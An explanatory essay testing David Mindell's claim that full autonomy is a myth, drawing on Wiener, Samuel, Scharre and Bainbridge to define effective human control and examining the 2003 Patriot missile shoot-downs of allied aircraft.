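# Automated systems that outran human oversight and the claim that full autonomy is a myth

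## The thesis that full autonomy is a myth

Automated systems are machines and programs that carry out a task without a person performing each step. An autopilot holds an airliner at its altitude, a trading program buys and sells shares, and an air-defence computer sorts the objects on its radar into friend and enemy. People normally stay involved by approving what the system proposes, by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong, or at least by keeping the power to switch it off. But several times since 1988, automated systems have done serious damage before anyone managed to stop them. Those episodes are relevant to a long-running dispute about whether any machine really acts on its own.

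In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), David Mindell argues that no machine works entirely independently of people, and that full autonomy is therefore a misleading idea of progress. Mindell is a historian of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a pilot, and an engineer who spent years building robots for deep-sea research.

### Three myths about machines

Mindell divides the mistaken belief into three myths. One, the myth of linear progress, is the idea that technology advances from machines with people inside them, to machines people operate remotely, to machines that need no people. His representative of this view is the political scientist Peter W. Singer, who wrote that policymakers and the technology itself were both taking control of machines away from humans. Mindell sees no evidence of this natural evolution and says all three kinds of machine change together.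 When unmanned aircraft enter ordinary airspace, for example, pilots of manned aircraft also have to work differently.

The myth of replacement is the belief that a machine takes over a human job one for one. Mindell compares it with the early idea of the railway as an iron horse. Trains were poor substitutes for horses, and they proved their worth when people learned to do new things with them. Automation tends to complicate a task and move the work elsewhere rather than simply mechanise it. Researchers who study how people and machines work together report the same thing. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) point out that the operators of a newly automated system must also monitor it.

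The last myth is full autonomy, the belief that robots can, now or one day, operate entirely by themselves. Mindell grants that machines act on their own for certain periods, but he writes that one wholly independent of human direction would be "a useless machine". However self-sufficient a system looks, he argues, "we can always find the wrapper of human control" that gives it a purpose. He writes that only a rock is truly autonomous, then withdraws even that example because the rock was formed by its surroundings.

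Mindell was not the first to call beliefs about autonomy myths. In 2013, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, attacked, among other beliefs, the idea that full autonomy would make human collaboration unnecessary. A 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, prompted their paper, and Mindell also quotes the Board. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), the report stressed that all autonomous systems are "supervised by human operators at some level", though the strength of that claim depends on what "at some level" means.

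### The evidence from sea, air, war and space

Mindell bases the thesis on stories of work in extreme environments, where people adopted robots decades ago because human bodies could not survive there unaided. He helped run one such robot, the undersea vehicle Jason, for the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. Jason carried very little computing power. Mindell (2015) explains in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* that even when Jason held a constant depth "automatically", the corrections came from a computer on the ship at the other end of its cable.

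Robots without a cable have more freedom, but only for a while. Three Remus vehicles found the wreck of Air France flight 447 on the floor of the Atlantic. They searched out of human reach and then returned to a ship, where a team of twelve engineers needed over an hour to download and process each load of data before anyone could judge which sonar echoes looked like debris. James Kinsey, a younger scientist at Woods Hole, wanted to give his vehicles more freedom to trace plumes of hot water to their source on the seabed. He decided against it because when a vehicle suddenly wandered off to the southwest, nobody on the ship could tell a clever decision from a malfunction.

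The space programme followed a similar course. In a 2015 talk at Google, Mindell recalled that the engineers of the Apollo computer had imagined an interface with two buttons, one for going to the Moon and one for coming home. The astronauts got a full set of controls instead, and on the first landing Neil Armstrong switched the computer to a less automatic mode to avoid a crater. Teams on Earth still plan the work of the Mars rovers, although a command may take twenty minutes to arrive. Some airlines have moved away from automatic landing systems, preferring a display that overlays guidance on the pilot's view of the runway while the pilot flies.

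Mindell's military example is the Predator, a remotely piloted American aircraft. In Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017), he recalls that its planners first envisioned it as fully autonomous. But a patrol of four aircraft, enough to watch one target around the clock, takes more than 150 people, according to Mindell in *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own*, and by 2009 the Predator occupied more than 9 percent of the air force's pilots.

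Mindell's conclusion, which he calls empirical, is that whatever robots do in the laboratory, "we tend to add more human approvals and interventions to govern their autonomy" once lives and expensive equipment are at stake. He thinks the best level of automation is about halfway to full autonomy. MIT News' *Robots and us* traces this idea to the MIT engineer Tom Sheridan, who devised a scale of automation from 1 to 10. Mindell's "perfect five" is a system that its user can shift up and down that scale as circumstances change.

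This evidence is hard to dismiss for costly vehicles, since the pattern recurs across decades and across organisations that had every reason to want fewer staff. But in nearly all of Mindell's examples, people have time to think and want to get the machine back. A Remus robot moves a little faster than a person walks, and a Predator can circle one farmhouse for hours. The Mars rovers are slow enough that their own lead scientist has remarked on it. A review of *Our Robots, Ourselves* in the Space Review reports Mindell's answer that speed was never the reason for going to Mars.

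Other machines leave no such time. A year after the book appeared, C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) quoted the Pentagon's chief information officer, Terry Halvorsen, who wanted security software that would detect an attack and quarantine part of the network at once, with no people involved, because "it's too fast". He was describing a wish, so his remark doesn't refute Mindell's thesis. But he had real resources at stake and was asking for fewer human approvals, which is the reverse of the tendency Mindell found.

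Mindell's opponents did not press the point at the time, according to the economist Robin Hanson in *Missing Engagement* on Overcoming Bias. Hanson looked through dozens of reviews in the 75 days after publication and found no thoughtful reply from anyone who expected rapid automation.

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

People use the terms in this dispute loosely. Mindell treats automation and autonomy as a difference of degree. Automation suggests a machine that follows a fixed procedure, like a washing machine, while autonomy suggests one that senses its surroundings and works out how to respond, like a robot vacuum cleaner that plans a way round a chair leg. Mindell's working definition of autonomy is "a human-designed means" of turning sensed data into purposeful plans and actions. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) reproduces the Defense Science Board's definition, which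 covers actions that are automatic or, "within specified boundaries", self-governing. Both definitions already include a person, either as the designer or as the one who specified the boundaries.

In supervisory control, a person sets the goal and checks on progress while a computer makes the moment-to-moment corrections. With cruise control, for example, the driver picks a speed and watches the road while the car works the throttle.

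The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop when the machine waits for a person's approval before each action, as when a banking app holds every payment until the customer confirms it. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as a shop assistant does with self-service tills. A human is out of the loop when no person can observe the machine and intervene in time. An airbag, for example, has to inflate before the driver can register the collision.

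Whether someone is out of the loop therefore depends on whether they have the time and knowledge to intervene, whatever their job description says. An assistant watching forty tills that all fail at once is still called a supervisor, but the supervision is nominal. Whether nominal supervision amounts to effective control depends on separate conditions.

### The origin claim and the control claim

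The thesis that full autonomy is a myth can mean two things. Mindell does not separate them, and the names below are not his. The weaker one is the origin claim, that people build their intentions and assumptions into every automated system. The stronger one is the control claim, which adds that people can guide or stop the system while it still matters. Someone who drops a match in dry grass is the origin of the fire but has no control over it an hour later.

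Mindell writes that "human intentions, plans, and assumptions are always built into machines." He says every operator deals with designers and programmers "who are still present inside" the machine, even if they wrote their code many years before.

He is less consistent about control. His sentence about the wrapper that "we can always find" sounds universal, but his empirical conclusion is only that people "tend to" add approvals, which allows exceptions. When he told MIT News that progress should lead to a point where "the car does what I want it to do", he was setting engineers a target rather than describing the machines they have built.

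Mindell conflates the two claims in one passage. He suggests that a spacecraft that lands "automatically" is really landing under the control of the programmers who gave it instructions months or years earlier, and adds in brackets that "we may need to update our notions of 'control'". That remark is not enough to support the claim that the programmers are in control. With a signal delay of twenty minutes each way, the landing may already be over when they see the descent going wrong, so although they wrote the instructions, they can no longer change the outcome.

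Elsewhere Mindell clearly sees the difference. Asked at Google about driverless cars, he objected to a car with no stop button because its design rests on the assumption that other people had already understood the driving task completely and that the person in the car has nothing to add. His objection is a good one, and it also applies to treating the origin claim as if it secured control, since a car with no stop button reflects its designers' intentions as much as any other car does.

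Mindell's opening story shows the gap. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The computers could have kept flying without the readings, but engineers had programmed them not to, so the automatic system shut itself off and left two startled pilots with a sound aircraft flying straight and level. One pulled back on his control stick and the other pushed forward. After about a minute they lost control, and more than two hundred people died. The origin claim holds here, because the programmers' decision set off the sequence. The control claim fails, even though two trained people sat at the controls with full authority over the aircraft. Mindell blames the abrupt handover, the poor cockpit displays and the pilots' faded manual skills. He evidently regards control as something engineers have to achieve and sometimes fail to.

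Without this distinction, no evidence could refute the thesis. Mindell himself called the landmine an autonomous weapon "without a lot of discrimination". A soldier buries it and leaves, and years later it explodes under whoever steps on it. A defender of the thesis can reply that somebody designed the fuse and somebody chose the field. That is true, but it would be true of every machine anyone could ever build. If the author of a program counts as "a human in the system", the thesis is true by definition of any human-designed machine, and decades of experience with submarines and spacecraft are irrelevant to it.

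Mindell told his audience at Google that his argument was empirical and that twenty more years might prove him wrong. He also told MIT News that he was not arguing from first principles. Taking him at his word means testing the control claim, because only that claim could turn out false.

The claim that an autonomous system's behavior originates in human decisions is still useful for showing where responsibility lies. One of the robot cars built for a Pentagon-sponsored race had a configuration file of 1,300 parameters, each of which a person had to set by hand. Knowing who chose the relevant number and why would help an inquiry after a crash, but it would not help anyone overseeing the car while it was driving.

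### Five cases for testing the control claim

Mindell did not draw his evidence from the environments where trading programs and malicious software operate, and these programs lack the features that made his vehicles governable. They act fast and can be copied freely. His remark that an independent machine would be useless is not reassuring either, because a program that is losing its owner's money is useless to the owner but keeps trading. Military air defence is closer to the settings he studied. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014), who share his view, even use the Patriot missile system to illustrate it in *Myths of Automation, Part 2*, with a case study of the system's fratricides, the military term for attacks on one's own or allied forces.

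Five cases, ordered from the most human supervision to the least, test the control claim. The question in each is whether the people nominally in charge could predict the system's behavior and correct it before serious harm occurred.

- Crews were there to approve the launches of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, when it shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.
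- At Knight Capital, an American trading firm, staff were monitoring the company's systems in 2012 when its software began sending the market orders that nobody had intended.
- In the flash crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as the programs and traders of many firms reacted to one another, with no single person supervising the whole.
- Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without a person starting each copy, have spread since 1988 with authors but no supervisors.
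- The authors of Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, designed it to do its work without them.

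## When supervision amounts to control

In 1960 the journal *Science* published Norbert Wiener's warning about automatic machines and, four months later, Arthur Samuel's rebuttal. Wiener was an MIT mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel was an IBM engineer who had programmed a computer to play checkers. They argued about whether people control a machine because they built it, which is the problematic step in Mindell's thesis.

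### Wiener and Samuel on machines and their makers

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He wrote that people often concluded from this that a machine must stay subject to its makers, who could interfere with it at any time. Wiener thought that people could be too slow to keep that control. Before a driver can notice danger and stop, the car may already have run into a wall. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but this could happen after the machine had finished its task, in which case human criticism of it is "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

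Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is useless to someone who doesn't know when to use it. He compared this to ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles work but the patient can't sense where the limbs are, and so can't stand up. In his industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This could happen even in a slow factory, because the owner can stop production on any day but doesn't find out in time that he should.

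Another of Wiener's examples was weaker because he equated losing to a machine with losing control of it. He reported that checkers machines could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play, and concluded that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". Samuel could still switch off his checkers program whenever he liked, even if it beat him every game.

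Samuel's reply appeared that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes his statement that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out that wasn't put in. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or are derived from those by the programmer's rules. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the "genie" line, including the words "Wiener, to the contrary". It also reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline in which IBM's experts assured the public that electronic brains were no threat.

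This is the origin claim, stated half a century before Mindell, and it can be true without weakening Wiener's argument about time. Wiener pointed out that machines may outdo people at a task "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". The only intentions behind the car that hits the wall are the driver's. Wiener also insisted that machines transcend the limitations of their designers, which made his case harder to defend and was unnecessary for his argument about time.

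Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the technology as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". His point about blame was fair, since the bottle factory fails because its owner gave it a foolish target. But in one of the drafts he also credited the computer with "a million-fold increase in speed" over the brain. Samuel counted that speed as an advantage, and Wiener derived the loss of control from it.

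### Prediction, correction and damage potential

Wiener used the phrase "effective control" without defining it. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defined it in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Under his definition, the operator must be able to predict accurately how the system will behave in the setting where it is used, including the conditions under which it will fail, and to correct it when it departs from what they intended.

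People who can predict a machine's behavior can keep it away from situations it cannot handle, but prediction becomes harder as the machine and its surroundings grow more complex. Scharre describes how the onboard computers of eight F-22 fighter jets all shut down as the jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone involved knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed its effect on the software. Complex systems may still behave predictably and safely under most conditions, so Scharre does not call them unpredictable. But nobody can check every condition, so the operators don't know exactly where the safe conditions end.

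When prediction fails, the outcome depends on what Scharre calls damage potential, the amount of damage a system could do before a person could correct it. This depends on two things:

- The inherent hazard is the harm that follows if the system does its task wrongly. It varies with both the task and the setting. A faulty toaster burns bread while a faulty car can kill someone, and the same car is less dangerous on a closed track than in a crowded street.
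- The time from failure to correction is how long the system can go on doing harm. A fast machine does more damage in that time than a slow one.

The human's position matters because it affects how long a faulty machine runs before someone stops it. A person in the loop can in principle prevent a second mistake after seeing the first, although Scharre adds in a footnote that this assumes the person has enough information to make approval more than a formality. A person on the loop has to work out what is wrong while the machine keeps going. With no human in either position, the machine continues until it finishes its task or runs out of something it needs, such as ammunition. If an organisation runs many identical copies, a flaw in one is probably present in all of them, so the damage the whole fleet could do matters too.

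Scharre also shows why having the controls doesn't guarantee control. A steering wheel gives an attentive person real control of a slow self-driving car, but Scharre calls the same wheel "merely the illusion of control" in a car moving at highway speed in dense traffic, especially if the person isn't paying attention.

Scharre's definition is too broad to serve as a test as it stands, because it counts any departure from the operator's intentions, however trivial, as a loss of effective control. No supervisor can prevent every error, and Scharre himself values the human mainly as a fail-safe who limits the damage after something has gone wrong. The threshold should therefore be serious harm, meaning harm to whatever the supervisor was there to protect, such as the lives of allied pilots for an air-defence crew or the firm's money for the staff of a trading firm.

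### The time condition

To intervene, a person has to notice the fault, find out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. A supervisor can prevent serious harm only if all of that fits into the time available:

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time to serious harm

Both times start when the fault occurs, which may be well before anyone could see it. The time to act runs until the machine has stopped, so it includes the wait after a person presses a button.

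Suppose a computer in a factory keeps 600 litres of corrosive cleaning fluid in a tank that holds 1,000. A valve sticks open and fluid pours in at 10 litres a second, so the tank will overflow in 40 seconds. An operator at a screen has a working stop button that closes the supply. She needs 5 seconds to notice that the level is rising, 10 to rule out a faulty gauge, 3 to decide and 2 to press the button. That takes 20 seconds in total, which leaves her 20 to spare.

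If the screen shows the level as it was 30 seconds ago, the operator still takes 20 seconds to stop the flow, but she starts 30 seconds late, so the flow stops 50 seconds after the fault. By then the tank has been overflowing for 10 seconds and 100 litres are on the floor. Her screen still shows 800 litres, which would leave plenty of room in the tank.

The operator in this factory did not have control, although an inspector would find that she was trained and had a working button and a written duty to use it. An inquiry would also find that she responded within 20 seconds of the first visible sign. A second operator at the same screen would not help, but halving the flow would, because the tank would then take 80 seconds to overflow. If the tank held water, the same delay would only leave the floor wet. Whether a supervisor has control therefore depends on the person, the equipment and the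 hazard together, and a change in any of them can create or remove control.

The condition is easier to meet when the machine waits for approval, but only if the person can safely take as long as they like over each decision. If a refusal or a delay could itself lead to disaster, the person approving has a deadline, just as a person on the loop does.

### Why supervisors need more time than designers expect

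The operator in the example was alert, and her 20 seconds are a generous assumption. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why the automation itself tends to lengthen every step. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

Detection suffers because people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge, citing earlier vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Engineers can add an alarm, but someone then has to notice when it stops working. Making the operator keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the trend becomes visible only once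 it is beyond control and much of the time before serious harm has passed.

Diagnosis takes time because it depends on knowing what the process was doing beforehand. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency has no such period and must act on very little information. They may also have lost the skill to act well, since physical skills deteriorate without use. An operator who has only watched for months may make the process oscillate while trying to steady it.

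The crash of Air France flight 447 shows that operators can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another. According to Scharre, the pilots correctly identified the loss of their airspeed readings eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected. But they then kept misreading what the aircraft was doing until it was too late to save it.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that no one can monitor a computer's decisions in real time. Engineers install the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, and weighs more factors, but they then ask a person to check that those decisions are correct. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". This goes a little too far as a general rule, because recognising a bad result is often easier than producing a good one. A dispatcher who could never work out the best routes for fifty lorries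 can still see that one of them is heading for the wrong country. Bainbridge leaves room for this when she says that a supervisor can judge only whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable. A supervisor who does this may catch gross errors but will miss any that look plausible.

Her paper is awkward for Mindell because she accepts his premise. She quotes colleagues who held that even highly automated systems need people to supervise, maintain and improve them, and she expected human involvement always to be substantial. But she thought the problem started there, because a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator whatever tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Her conclusion also helps explain why his examples turned out so well. She wrote that people are impressive problem solvers when they have time but much less effective under pressure, and the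 engineers who examined the Remus vehicles' sonar data on a ship had time.

### What a supervisor needs besides time

A supervisor who has enough time to intervene also needs accurate information about the system, enough understanding to interpret it, a working way to stop or redirect the system, and the authority to use it. Time does not help if the display is wrong or the controls do not work.

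A German team of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists reached a similar list by asking what someone must have in order to reduce risk. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
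- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing and which intervention would help.
- Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk, weighed sensibly against other interests.

Causal power includes having a working way to stop the system. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system, such as a stop button that malfunctions or a workplace that ignores the overseer's interventions by default. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive. A button that halts an entire production line gives the overseer causal power, even if the manager would hate for anyone to press it.

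Authority is worth listing separately because a person may be physically able to stop a system but not be allowed to. If a night-shift worker has to phone a director before pressing the button, the call counts towards the time to decide. Permission may not be enough either. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may leave a bad decision alone if they must file a report every time they override a system and fear they will have no good explanation.

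Epistemic access requires both information and understanding, and either can fail without the other. The operator with the delayed screen understood the tank but had old information. The pilots of flight 447 had plenty of current information but misunderstood it. An overseer needs only enough knowledge to do the job, but not everyone has that much. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's argument that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for and would be useless if they had to take over.

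The other two conditions concern the overseer's state and motives. Even a conscientious overseer lacks self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense if watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A system that usually works well adds to the danger because it encourages automation bias, which is uncritical trust in what the system reports. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions with findings from design workshops and from research on what makes work satisfying. It recommends work in which overseers can see that their contribution matters and can master the system. This might well improve attention and motivation, but it would not help a supervisor whose screen is half a minute behind.

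Research on whether people can meet these conditions has produced mixed results. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught a machine's errors and others in which they trusted it too much or overrode it when it was right. Lawmakers have nevertheless come to rely on human oversight. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Critics reply that governments should ask for evidence that people can oversee a system effectively before requiring human oversight.

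### Responsibility and the word "meaningful"

Much of the philosophical and legal debate uses the phrase "meaningful human control" rather than "effective control", and writers disagree about whether the two are the same. Scharre separates them. He holds that the question of what makes control meaningful involves legal and moral responsibility, and he sets that question aside to deal only with safety. Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and connect safety directly with responsibility. On their account, an overseer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective.

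If they are right, a supervisor in name only cannot prevent the harm and does not deserve moral blame for failing to prevent it. But under their definition, people are responsible for particular aspects of the world, so a commander who knowingly launches a weapon that nobody can recall may still be responsible for the launch, even though no one can control what follows.

People seem to sense the difference when they are supervising. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people who had no real choice thought they knew less, and felt less causally connected to the crash, than people who could choose. This finding is about how people see their own position, which they can misjudge in either direction. For example, someone whose button doesn't work may feel fully in control until they press it.

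### The airbag and control in advance

An airbag is a difficult case for any test of control that relies on supervision. It inflates within a few hundredths of a second, before the driver can detect the collision. The driver also has no button to press and would not know whether the airbag should inflate. The driver therefore fails every condition for a supervisor, but few people would say that a car with an airbag is out of control.

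An airbag doesn't need the driver's supervision because engineers did the relevant work beforehand. They chose the signal that triggers the bag, crashed test cars to see whether it fired when it should, and gave it a single action that ends almost as soon as it begins. If the airbag waited for the driver's approval, it would inflate too late to protect anyone. Requiring more human approval can therefore reduce control over the outcome, which limits Mindell's finding that people add approvals as the stakes rise.

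Bainbridge drew the same conclusion for industrial plants. When a process can be left alone for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. When a failure develops within seconds, she wrote, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. A stock exchange's circuit breaker, which halts trading automatically after a steep fall in prices, applies the same principle to markets.

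In Scharre's terms, nobody can correct an airbag while it operates, so control over it depends entirely on prediction. Engineers who had thought only of grown men, for instance, might choose a force that injures a child, and nobody could intervene to prevent the injury. The manufacturer could redesign the bag after the first accident, but by then every car of that model would have the same flaw. Wiener had this problem in mind when he wrote that people who use machines too fast to interrupt had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

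Decisions made in advance count as control only when the people making them can predict the machine's behavior well enough to keep the harm within limits they have chosen. The engineers of an airbag have this control because they can say before any crash roughly when it will fire and how much harm it could do, and they can test whether they are right. A soldier who buries a landmine also makes a decision in advance, but he lacks control because he cannot say who will step on it ten years later. The origin claim therefore still fails, because every machine has a designer who decided something beforehand, including machines whose harm no one can predict.

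An automated system is therefore under effective control if either its supervisors can step in before serious harm occurs or its designers have set limits that hold when nobody steps in. Many systems rely partly on each, and these can be more dangerous than they look. The designers may expect a supervisor to catch whatever they failed to foresee, while the supervisor assumes that the designers have dealt with anything too fast to catch. A fault that is both unforeseen and fast will then get past them both.

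## Human approval in the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot crews came closer to supervising their system properly than the people in any of the other four cases. Trained soldiers sat at the consoles, overseen by a headquarters, and could call off a missile even after launch. Yet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft within eleven days, killing all three airmen aboard. Between the two shoot-downs, an American fighter pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him.

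### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

The US Army fielded the Patriot in January 1984 as a defence against aircraft, and from 1988 engineers upgraded it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles too. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where the crew works. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force command above it normally decides whether they may fire.

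The radar detects an object and follows its path, which operators call a track. A computer works out from the object's flight and other characteristics what it probably is, and the crew sees a symbol for that type. The crew should then add whatever they know that the computer doesn't, check the rules of engagement and decide whether to shoot. The psychologist John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, who worked on the system for more than 35 years and studied the shoot-downs for the Army, describes two modes for the last step:

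- In semi-automatic mode, the battery will not fire until an operator authorises it, so the human is in the loop.
- In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop.

Engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks so much automation made sense for the opening salvo of a nuclear war. But Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence what the computer does. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the software too "brittle", or unreliable in unusual situations, for use against aircraft. The Army therefore originally told crews not to use the automatic mode. They began using it in the Gulf War of 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too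 fast for a person to take part in every step.

Friendly aircraft identify themselves through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A station on the ground sends a signal, and equipment on the aircraft answers with a code. The two IFF modes that matter here, out of five, are the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed doesn't answer either.

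### The Tornado

A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated the loss of the British aircraft, a Tornado GR4 (serial number ZG710). The Ministry of Defence published a summary of the board's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

Before the mission, ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment and found it working. The board found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation after that. The most likely explanation was a loss of power, and some power failures of this kind produced no warning in the cockpit. The navigator checked the switches at the right times and found them correctly set. The crew could use the procedure for returning with a broken IFF only if they knew that theirs was broken.

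A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the machine was running itself. The battery could send Mode 4 interrogations, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board thought the poor connection might have made the codes hard to get.

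As the Tornado, the second of a pair, began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so they directly threaten a Patriot crew. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They interrogated it and got no reply.

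The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to FlightGlobal, they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had shot down an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

Published accounts give different dates for the collision. The Ministry of Defence puts it at 23:48 on 22 March, or 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, and the RAF confirms that the earlier time is GMT. Both dates are therefore correct, but Scharre's date of 24 March is wrong.

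### The F-16

On 25 March, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had targeted his aircraft. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. Scharre reports that the missile destroyed the radar but killed nobody. The AI Incident Database reproduces the account of a television reporter travelling with the battery, who saw a flash of white light and thought Iraqi mortars were attacking.

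This time the pilot misjudged the situation. A device correctly indicated that a radar had locked on to him, but not whose radar it was. Like the Patriot crew three days earlier, he thought he was about to be shot at and fired on his own side in self-defence.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

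On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala in central Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that he had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

In Hawley's account, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. He either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. The missile flew towards the supposed target and switched on its seeker. It found White's aircraft instead and killed him. Scharre treats this last step as a possibility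 rather than an established fact.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different account, published by US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to headquarters, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators elsewhere more confident that it was a missile, and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles.

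These two accounts contradict each other on whether headquarters meant to fire and whether the track came from a real aircraft or from interference. Central Command did not explain how so many operators could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile. A false track would explain it, so Hawley's version is more plausible on that point, although he published it fourteen years later in what he calls a mostly personal story.

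### Training crews to trust the machine

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The board also identified three shortfalls related to the accidents.

Mode 4 identification "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises before the war, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. The military's air-defence systems also shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Lastly, Patriot's displays, software and operating rules didn't suit the war. The protocol was "largely automatic" and operators learned to trust the software, which would have been sensible under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq they faced nine missiles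 among tens of thousands of friendly flights.

The British board reached similar conclusions about the Tornado. It thought the computer's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew had trained fully, but on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and they had little practice recognising false alarms. The planners who set the Tornado's route home had also failed to consider where the Patriot batteries were.

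In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Vane was also worried about what he saw as his operators' absolute trust in automation. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced that trust to decisions that people had made long before the war:

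- Designers automated what they could and left the operators to deal with the rest, without working out what those remaining tasks were or whether anyone could do them.
- Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified objects. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and warnings about it did not reach the crews' training.
- The apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army complacent. The Patriot community's culture became one of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."
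- Training consisted largely of rote drills. Crews who were good at the drills thought they were ready for combat.
- The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, both at the batteries and at battalion headquarters.

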